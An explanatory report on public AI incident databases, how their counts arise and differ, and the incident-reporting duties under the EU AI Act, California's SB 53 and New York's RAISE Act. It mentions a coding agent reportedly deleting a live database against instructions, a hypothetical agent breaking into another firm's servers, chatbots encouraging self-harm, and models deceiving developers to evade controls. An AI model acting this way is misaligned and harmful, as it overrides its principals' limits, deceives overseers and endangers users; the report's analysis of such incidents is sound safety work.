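# Counting AI incidents and estimating catastrophic risk: data sources and when independent estimates agree

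## What is counted, and what it means for counts to converge

Several organisations keep public lists of events in which artificial intelligence caused harm, from car crashes to court filings with invented citations. Governments, researchers and insurers use the totals to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, and sometimes to estimate how likely a very large disaster is. The two main lists are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AIID, an open archive that started in 2020, relies on people to send in articles and on editors to review them. The Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to sort news from around the world.

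AIID and the OECD monitor report very different totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. For the OECD monitor, it gives a six-month average of 326 incidents a month, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. AIID's 362 a year is about 30 a month, so the monitor adds incidents roughly eleven times as fast. Stanford HAI's chart leaves out hazards, meaning events that could have done harm, so they do not explain the difference. The gap is smaller in the running totals. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The monitor's total is about six times AIID's without the hazards and ten times with them.

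The OECD's definition of an incident is the stricter one, at least on near misses.

### Incident, hazard, near miss, report

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident but has no recorded harm. A near miss is a hazard in which the chain of events leading to harm had begun but something stopped it. A report is one article, filing or submission about an incident, and one incident may have dozens of reports.

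The meaning of "incident" varies considerably. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, noted that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their own working definition includes near misses. In aviation, a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone (Partnership on AI, *When AI Systems Fail*). An aviation incident is therefore close to what AI researchers call a near miss.

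A third list, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project. It covers controversies as well as incidents, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The table compares the three lists' definitions. AIID's comes from Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the OECD's comes from its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and AIAAIC's is quoted in Agarwal and Nene (2025), *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

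| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment", involving an AI system | A "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | An event or series of events in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed harm |
| Near miss | An incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | No separate rule in the definition | A hazard |
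| Possible harm, no event yet | An "issue", outside the incident total | May enter as a controversy | A hazard, if the harm is plausible |

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it has led to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws that protect basic, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. AIAAIC does not require harm. Agarwal and Nene, who used an earlier wording of the OECD definition, cite an AIAAIC entry that does not meet it, about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. In May 2024 AIAAIC held 905 incidents and AIID held 657.

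Written definitions also leave more to judgement than they seem to. In an early batch of labelled records on the AI Incident Database's site, coders marked 41 incidents as having caused harm and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for 44. "Hazard" is an even looser term. In late June 2026, the OECD's list of incidents and hazards included a Finnish government plan to use AI across the public sector, under a headline about job losses.

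### One event in three lists

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain's AI system misreads a prescription, and a patient takes ten times the right dose and is hospitalized. The local paper covers it that week. A month later her family sues, and the national papers report the story. In the autumn a regulator publishes its findings.

In AIID this is one incident with at least three reports. Atherton and McGregor say explicitly that a later lawsuit or a regulator's response does not by itself create a second record. AIAAIC would presumably also have one entry, since the event was sudden, became public and caused a loss. The OECD monitor might have one, two or three, depending on whether the lawsuit and the findings are merged with the original story. Its software gathers articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The software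 then compares each new item with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and uses a language model to decide whether to merge them.

Small changes to the case move it in and out of the totals:

| Change to the case | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visiting nurse notices the dose before the patient takes it | One incident (near harm) | Probably none, as there was no loss | One hazard |
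| The software catches its own error | Usually none: a built-in safeguard worked | Probably none | Perhaps a hazard, if the press covers it |
| A newspaper describes wrong doses across the chain but no particular patient | An issue | Possibly one, as a controversy | A hazard, or an incident if the filter misreads it |
| Nobody outside the pharmacy hears of it | None | None | None |

AIID can also count the same harm twice. If the same fault hurt patients in five towns, editors could keep one record for the whole episode and another for a single town whose case has its own date, victim or consequences. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) concluded from more than 750 incidents that some patterns are structurally ambiguous, so better editing will not remove the problem entirely.

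Nobody seems to have measured how much of the overall elevenfold gap comes from splitting and stray stories, but Mengesha and colleagues give one example. They searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2025 the OECD monitor returned 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and composite stories (articles about a pattern, with no single event behind them), three individual cases remained. AIID returned 12 matches, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composites. The OECD monitor therefore had about six times as many matches but half as many individual cases, which shows that the larger total is not necessarily the more complete one. The 25-fold reduction in the OECD count can't be assumed for its other figures, because the two searches used different filters and chatbot suicides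 drew unusually heavy and prolonged coverage.

The monitor's volume is also unclear from the OECD's methodology page, which gives about 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.

### Three factors behind a raw count

Suppose that someone has removed every duplicate. The count still mixes three things, which Mengesha and colleagues separate: how much people use the systems (the exposure), how often harm occurs per use (the harm rate), and how likely a harm is to reach the list. In symbols,

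count = exposure × harm rate × probability of being reported.

With made-up figures for a chatbot:

| | Conversations | Harms per 10,000 | Harms | Share reported | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second year, if use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, if press interest doubles | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, if both double and the harm rate halves | 2,000,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

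The count doubles in every version of the second year, but the chatbot's harm rate is unchanged in the first two and halved in the last. Someone who sees only the counts of 10 and 20 cannot tell which version occurred. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure and an account of the bias in coverage.

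In the self-harm case, the factors changed by very different amounts. Between 2024 and 2025, matches rose from 2 to 12 in AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that, over the same period, US conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those that drew a harmful reply rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, exposure tripled while harm rose by a factor of 1.7, so the harm rate fell from 60% to about a third.

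That fall in the harm rate deserves some suspicion because it relies on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The calculation takes the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, which OpenAI published as 0.15%, and applies it to all chatbots. This share enters both the harm and the exposure, so it cancels out of the rate. The rate then depends on the proportion of bad replies from successive ChatGPT models, which Mengesha and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's tests and extended to its competitors. They are cautious about the result too, and after allowing for error they give a 58.6% probability that exposure was rising while the harm rate fell. Even so, this rough rate points in the opposite direction from the raw counts.

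The third factor, reporting, is the hardest to observe. One rough check is whether stories about AI harm are growing faster than stories about AI in general. According to the OECD's page for the monitor, incidents are a falling share of all AI news, while an OECD presentation at AAAI 2026, an AI research conference, described the share as stable. On either account, much of the rise in the monitor has accompanied a rise in AI coverage of every kind. That does not show that harm is flat, since coverage may be growing because people use AI more. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) covers only which themes, such as child safety or cyberattacks, make up a growing or shrinking share of the coverage.

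### Convergence and its imitations

Estimates converge when separate analysts, using separate data, estimate the same quantity and their results agree within stated uncertainty. The headline figures, AIID's 362 and the monitor's 326 a month, measure different quantities. The first is a count of edited events, including near misses, and the second is a count of news clusters that software labelled as harmful. The two figures therefore cannot converge, and strictly speaking they do not conflict either. Stanford HAI also gives no margin of error for either figure, though it does mention that AIID's totals for past years keep changing.

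Repetition is easier to spot than the other kind of false agreement. TIME reported in January 2026 that AI incidents were rising, and Stanford HAI's report also described a rise, but both used AIID data, Stanford HAI for its main series. A policymaker who read both would have seen the same estimate twice. More outlets repeating that estimate would add no independent evidence, however reputable they were.

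A shared input is harder to detect, because the analysts have worked separately. Stanford HAI observes that AIID and the OECD monitor track incidents differently and that both show a sharp increase. But both depend mainly on news articles, and Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the sources overlap substantially. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI harms, both counts would rise even if the harms themselves had not changed, as in the press-interest row of the chatbot table. The joint rise is good evidence that the press is publishing more stories about AI harm, but much weaker evidence that harm per use is increasing. A third news-based database with the same slope would hardly strengthen the evidence about harm per use.

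A real test of convergence needs a source other than news reports, such as hospital records, insurance claims or the crash reports that car companies must file. If an estimate from one of these matched a news-based estimate of the same harm, over the same period and within both margins of error, a shared fault in press coverage could not explain the match. Formal tests can then measure how closely the estimates agree, but they are of little use until someone has traced the source of each number.

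### Statistics that bear on catastrophe

A catastrophe-relevant statistic is a figure that people use to judge the chance or size of a very large harm. The annual AIID total is a poor candidate because the database's editors accept incidents such as a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension. A few hundred more of those would be very weak evidence about the odds of a disaster that kills thousands.

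A count of incidents is relevant to catastrophic risk when the incidents could have grown into a catastrophe and someone can say roughly how often such incidents do. A near miss in which an AI agent almost escaped its operators' control meets the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because the rate at which near misses become catastrophes is unknown when no catastrophe has happened. Expert probability estimates don't require a known rate, but they measure what experts believe.

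The best records of such events may also stay unpublished. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a few frontier AI developers to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires anyone to publish the reports.

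## Choosing among the public incident databases

The reports that companies file under SB 53 and the RAISE Act may never become public, so anyone who needs a figure now must rely mainly on lists compiled from news and other open sources. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must pass six filters to appear on one of these lists: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

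### One harm and six filters

One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. An applicant sees only a refusal, so she may never detect the harm. If she suspects unfair treatment, she has to attribute it to the software rather than the bank, which is the more obvious culprit. Someone has to record the case, and the record has to still exist after the bank replaces the model. Someone who knows of the record then has to disclose it, perhaps to a journalist. At the next step, called the capture filter, the resulting article has to reach a database's contributors or turn up in its software's search. Finally, the case has to fit the database's definition.

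Mengesha and colleagues don't quantify the filters, so the pass rates below are made up. Each rate applies only to events that passed the previous filter. Both columns start with 10,000 harmful events.

| Filter | Shocking chatbot replies in the US: pass rate | Events left | Biased credit scores: pass rate | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 8,100 | 25% | 1,000 |
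| Recording | 90% | 7,290 | 50% | 500 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 6,561 | 10% | 50 |
| Capture | 90% | 5,905 | 40% | 20 |
| Scope | 90% | 5,314 | 90% | 18 |

For the credit scores, 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0018, so 18 events in 10,000 reach the database. Nine in ten chatbot events pass each filter, but the six filters together remove nearly half. The database would contain about 300 chatbot incidents for every credit incident, even though the two harms were equally common.

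Companies have the most control over recording and disclosure, and they have a legal reason to do little of either. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a company's written account of a harm can become evidence against it in court. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same functions without using the word "harm".

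McGregor, who founded AIID, does not estimate how many incidents go unrecorded, but the database's history fits his explanation. Its editors began collecting official responses from the companies involved in incidents but received very few, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which analyzes 962 AIID incidents and their 4,743 reports.

### Current totals

How an organisation compiles its database affects which kinds of incidents it covers and how many of them it records. Besides AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, there is now a specialist list of failures by AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a code terminal or an email account. Kumar, HN and colleagues published it in *The Agent Incident Registry* in September 2026.

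| List | Total | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents | Spring 2026 |
| AIID | Newest incident has the number 1812 | 8 November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Spring 2026 |
| OECD monitor | About 17,048 incidents and hazards | 16 September 2026 |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards | 10 November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | 905 incidents | May 2024 |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records | 5 September 2026 |

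The spring figures are from Mengesha and colleagues. The autumn figures are from the home pages of the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each dated by its newest entry. AIID's 1812 is an ID number, not an exact count. Editors had assigned 1,470 ID numbers by the end of April, around ten more than the number of incidents Mengesha and colleagues counted that spring, so the November total is probably close to 1,800. The total on the OECD's home page includes both incidents and hazards. If the spring proportions still hold, about 12,000 of the 18,935 are incidents.

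### AIID: submissions and editors

By spring 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each, and the other 934 were anonymous. Mengesha and colleagues found that most contributors come across an article and send it in, while some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to follow foreign coverage. The list therefore depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people reads. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and contributors submit only some of that coverage.

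The AI Incident Database's editors then accept or reject each report under a "growing rule set", so they might accept a borderline event today that they would have rejected in an early year.

Editors also look for incidents themselves. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the category for political influence operations. Atherton warns against reading such counts as a measure of harm. Read that way, these would suggest that Kosovo was the world centre of AI propaganda.

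One entry can cover one victim or thousands. In the same batch, a single entry covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms in AIID's 12 self-harm matches for 2025. The estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025, with nearly all of the harms coming from two composite stories.

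AIID's trend could be biased in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI raises the number of submissions, so incidents appear to grow with use. But as AI becomes routine, ordinary failures may no longer be news. The proposal states only a suspicion that under-reporting is by far the larger effect.

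Under a trial that the AI Incident Database announced in *Funding the AIID* in January 2026, partner firms that sell AI safety and compliance services get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. These firms have a commercial interest in a long list of harms, although that doesn't mean they influence what the editors accept.

### The OECD monitor: news clusters and language models

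The OECD monitor takes its material from Event Registry rather than from contributors. Event Registry is a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the groups each day involve AI. According to the OECD, a small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label among its articles. An event first classified as an incident can therefore become a hazard if one article reports actual harm but two others speculate about possible harm.

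The models apply the definitions broadly. Of the ten entries dated 10 November 2026, they classified six as incidents and four as hazards. The hazards include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres.

Coverage of an incident often continues for months or years, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so the monitor's four-day window probably splits some incidents into several entries. Anyone who uses the monitor to count incidents has to remove these duplicates first.

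That work is harder because the monitor has no bulk download. Users can export at most 100 results at once, so Mengesha and colleagues had to search one period at a time and combine the files.

A long time series from the OECD monitor also mixes methods, because the OECD used older machine-learning methods before November 2024 and is still relabelling the earlier entries with the new ones. A jump around that date could come from the change of method, and relabelling may also explain part of the recent growth. The monitor's total grew by about 34 entries a day between mid-September and 10 November, so of the two daily averages on its methodology page, 30 now looks more realistic than 10.

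### AIAAIC and the Agent Incident Registry

AIAAIC's curators select entries by hand. *AI incident monitoring*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong of which databases could use more funding, describes AIAAIC as having weekly updates and a strong grassroots approach, but also a poorly organised index and a heavy dependence on two people. If either of them stopped work for a while, the count could fall even if incidents had not become less frequent.

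The Agent Incident Registry has a narrower scope and a more explicit procedure. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After they merged duplicates, 487 remained, each with a supporting quotation. In one of these incidents, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

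Most of the records are not incidents in the sense used here. In 285 of them, researchers disclosed a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved actual harm. The other 202 are attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of those caused harm. The overall share with harm, 38%, depends mostly on how many security researchers publish their findings. Kumar and colleagues say that it does not measure the risk of using an agent.

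The research site embracethered.com is the largest source, with 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, which covers generative AI systems that took the action themselves. None of the 75 involved actual harm, so when Kumar and colleagues remove the site, the number of harmful records stays at 81 and their share rises from 24% to 31%. The share reaches 40% when they remove the ten largest sites. The usual statistical margin on the 24% is 20% to 29%, calculated as if every record were independent. Allowing for records that come from the same site widens the margin to between 15% and 38%, but this still doesn't account for other links between records, such as two sites covering the same campaign.

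Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. This matters for choices about what to collect, but less for the use they recommend, which is to check whether safety tests cover the ways agents fail. They compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker always triggers the failure, whereas the registry has 92 failures with no attacker. The registry can reveal such a gap even if it is far from complete.

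### From event to entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a public chart of reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* defines as the time between an incident and its first published report. An analyst also needs to know how long incidents take to enter the database, and the event dates in Atherton's roundup give a rough answer. AIID added incidents 1471 to 1592 between May and July 2026, and 119 of them have a date. Of these, 41 took place in the same three months, 31 between January and April, and 47 in 2025 or earlier. The median date is 15 March, so the typical delay is around three months. Some delays are far longer, such as that for a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

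Counting incidents by event date always makes the latest months look too quiet, because many of their incidents have yet to be entered, while counting by entry date partly measures how much work the editors did. The editors added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's roundup of February 2026, and then 148 between May and July. Judging by the ID numbers, they added about 190 more between August and early November.

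The OECD monitor is much faster. Its software runs every day on events from one to four days earlier. But the date on an entry can be the date of the news coverage, and the harm may be old. An incident dated 10 November 2026 is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator, prompted by an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. On 9 November, the monitor added cases of South Korean pupils cheating in exams with smart glasses in 2023.

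### Events that the lists miss

Slow harms are probably the most serious omission. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combined AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor to study 1,331 incidents involving children, but it warns that emotional dependence or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that someone can report. All of the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child. Combining more news-based databases would not solve this. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and platform data for harms that are too private to report and for those, such as sexual deepfakes, that are too common for newspapers to cover every case.

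The incident databases very likely favour English-speaking countries, as researchers often say, but the evidence is thin. Our World in Data (2026) notes that AIID probably undercounts incidents in regions with less media coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Neither the study of children nor the Agent Incident Registry recorded where incidents took place, so neither can be used to measure the gap.

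Atherton's search in Kosovo is better evidence, because it shows how much local reporting one editor could find in a small country. The OECD monitor may cover non-English-speaking countries better. Only four of its ten entries for 10 November came from English-speaking countries, though one day's list is a very small sample.

Much less is known about labour harms. AIID put only five of its 148 new incidents from May to July in the category for economic and employment harms, which also includes disputes over fuel and rent prices, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation. Part of the reason is probably that job cuts are hard to attribute to AI when an employer has several reasons for them, and a job that a company never advertises leaves no event to report.

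The OECD monitor does include layoffs, but its entries record different kinds of figures that are hard to add together. One incident covers 850 planned job cuts at the airline Qantas, and another covers a survey in which 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI were later asked to return. Neither database can support an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

### Which list for which purpose

None of the four databases records exposure, so calculating a harm rate requires outside data. For self-driving cars, the crash reports that companies must file are a better starting point. Where no such reports exist, AIID is usually the best choice for counting incidents, because its editors have already removed many of the duplicates and irrelevant stories that users of the OECD monitor would have to find themselves.

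| Purpose | List | Unit | Inclusion rule | Delay | Bulk access | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count or study individual cases | AIID | Edited incident, sometimes a cluster of them | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | About three months, sometimes years | Full download | Contributors' reading and editors' searches |
| Spot new themes quickly, or find foreign news | OECD monitor | Group of news articles | Models judge that AI caused harm or plausibly could | One to four days after coverage begins | No; 100 results per export | Split events, forecasts and policy stories |
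| Find disputes without a clear harm | AIAAIC | Incident or controversy | Curators' choice, including algorithms and automation | Weekly updates; time from event unknown | Central index, poorly organised | Dependence on two people |
| Design safety tests for AI agents | Agent Incident Registry | Event, campaign or vulnerability | Agent-specific mechanism, with a supporting quotation | Nothing after 5 September 2026 | Full data with the paper | Security researchers' output and English-language searches |

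## Using incident reports that the law requires

A reporting law can remove two weaknesses of incident lists compiled from news. Legislators set the criteria in advance, and the report must come from the company, which often learns of a failure before journalists do. But a count of these reports includes only incidents that meet the criteria, which are narrow for AI.

The main reporting duties are in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI-specific mandate as of May 2026, but that leaves out Illinois's SB 315 and China. Anyone adding Illinois should work from the current text of SB 315. In China, a regulation of August 2023 requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.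 Illegal content need not have harmed anyone, so a count of it would not be comparable with counts of incidents reported under the other laws.

### Who reports what

Two articles of the AI Act separately require incident reports. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. These are companies that market AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, or as a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models behind chatbots and agents.

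The Article 73 column below follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the July 2026 changes in the text of the Act. The California column follows summaries by two law firms, McGuireWoods (2025) and Mayer Brown (2025).

| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers |
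| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after the company becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
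| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

Under the EU's definition, a serious incident directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) aims to align reporting with the OECD's framework where possible, but the two definitions still differ. If an AI system caused a power cut that engineers soon reversed, the OECD could count it as an incident, but it would not meet the EU's infrastructure test because the disruption was reversible. Mengesha and colleagues object that the EU definition excludes many harms that most people would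 consider serious.

California's threshold is much higher. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), critical safety incidents include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. In its analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also covers some thefts of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. Mayer Brown lists several exclusions from catastrophic risk, including lawful federal government activity.

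Sources differ on who must report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary limits the duty to large frontier developers, whereas Mayer Brown and the Assembly's analysis refer to any frontier developer. Members of the public can also file reports, under the section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces. A total of "reports received" could therefore mix company filings with complaints from the public.

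New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and does not require anyone to publish the reports.

For general-purpose models, the EU has added a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show compliance. Its Measure 3.5 calls for them to collect and analyse data on models already in use, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor the Act's monitoring rules specify a method of analysis. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) similarly criticised the Code's third draft for requesting a "root cause analysis" of each incident without explaining how to do one or what evidence it needed. Two developers with equally harmful models could therefore report different numbers of incidents because one searched harder for them.

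### From EU reports to an EU total

If a hiring system unlawfully rejects applicants in three EU countries, its provider may have to report to the authorities of all three, and Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report followed by a full one. One incident could therefore produce six reports, so duplicates would have to be removed before counting incidents, just as with news articles.

Other incidents never enter the Article 73 count because another law covers them. If the AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The provider reports deaths and injuries under the medical device rules instead. The same limit applies to listed high-risk uses where other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties. An annual Article 73 total could therefore include no deaths from AI diagnostic devices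 in a year that had several, even if every company obeyed the law.

Since the July amendments, a company that builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system on top of it usually reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The amended Act keeps exceptions for areas with their own supervisors, including critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. The lack of a duty to publish is the bigger obstacle, because the Commission should eventually hold nearly all the reports and could produce a single total. National authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident, and the Act treats the AI Office as part of the Commission.

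### When Article 73 starts

Commentary from before July 2026 and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* both give August 2026 as the start date. That date is now doubtful because the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026.

Under the amended text, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. One exception postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to that status, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed rules are in Chapter III. The exception does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 73.

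On a literal reading, the duty to report began in August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists it as in force from that date. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for incident reporting as well.

The bank's reading is more convincing in practice. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and it is hard to identify them until the rules that define high risk apply. The Omnibus also moved the deadline for the Commission's template on monitoring products after sale, a companion duty in the same chapter, from February 2026 to September 2027. The new deadline is three months before the first of the later dates, which suggests that legislators expected monitoring and incident reporting to start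 together. Under either reading, a usable series of Article 73 reports is unlikely before December 2027.

Even then, there will be few reports at first, because systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As companies replace old systems with new ones, the reporting duty will cover more systems, so the number of reports could rise for years even if the rate of harm stays flat.

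Article 55 began to apply earlier, on 2 August 2025, though providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office may therefore already hold reports about general-purpose models.

### Two events under four duties

Two hypothetical events show how much it matters which law is used. In one, a user dies by suicide after weeks of conversations in which a general-purpose chatbot encouraged him. In the other, an unreleased AI agent breaks into another company's servers without permission during its developer's tests and copies customer records. The repairs cost $5 million, and no one is injured.

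| | Suicide after chatbot conversations | Break-in by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, unless the chatbot has a high-risk use | No, unless the agent has a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk and contributed to the death | Unclear for an unreleased model; probably yes for a released one |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | No, unless the agent's deception of its developer meets the law's test |
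| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably not | Perhaps, as a loss of control |

Article 73 does not cover an ordinary chatbot because companionship and general conversation are not on the list of high-risk uses, though it would cover a chatbot that a hospital used to triage emergency patients. Article 55 applies regardless of how people use the system, so the death would count if the developer's model led to it, even indirectly. But someone has to establish that link, and the developer may have only the conversations as evidence.

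One death is far below California's catastrophic threshold. A lawyer could try to argue that the developer had lost control of the chatbot, but a harmful reply to a user doesn't fit that phrase well. None of these laws would count a harmful reply that led to no injury either. We therefore can't use Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of about 4 million such conversations in the US in 2025 to predict how many reports the laws will produce.

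The break-in is harder to classify. The AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that an agent with access to other companies' servers was being tested in such conditions. If the model had already been on the market, the theft of customer records would probably count as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

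California's law does cover incidents involving unreleased models, and reports must indicate whether an incident was associated with a developer's internal use of a model. But loss of control counts under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury, and $5 million is 0.5% of the $1 billion in the Assembly's analysis. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer first judges whether an incident qualifies, and its report must explain why it does. The state would not necessarily learn about incidents that the developer judged not to qualify.

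The AI Incident Database would accept both a chatbot death and a break-in if the press reported them. California's first summary could list zero incidents even if several of each happened that year.

### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

Higher or lower thresholds would change these results, but legislators also have to decide what a reporting system is for. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. They distinguish learning how to prevent future harm from holding someone accountable for past harm. One system can in theory do both, but few do, because people volunteer less information to an agency that can fine them for it. The Commission wants to use Article 73 both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability, so it faces this conflict.

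One suggested solution is to run several reporting systems, each with a single goal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and other groups. An AI regulator could similarly run a confidential channel for engineers and a separate system for user complaints, which could lead to audits.

Records are also more complete when more kinds of people report. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other people had already filed. AI regulators should not expect to approach 91% by copying the FAA's forms, because a person who has had a harmful conversation with a chatbot may not recognise it as an incident, whereas a pilot usually knows that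 a bird has hit the plane.

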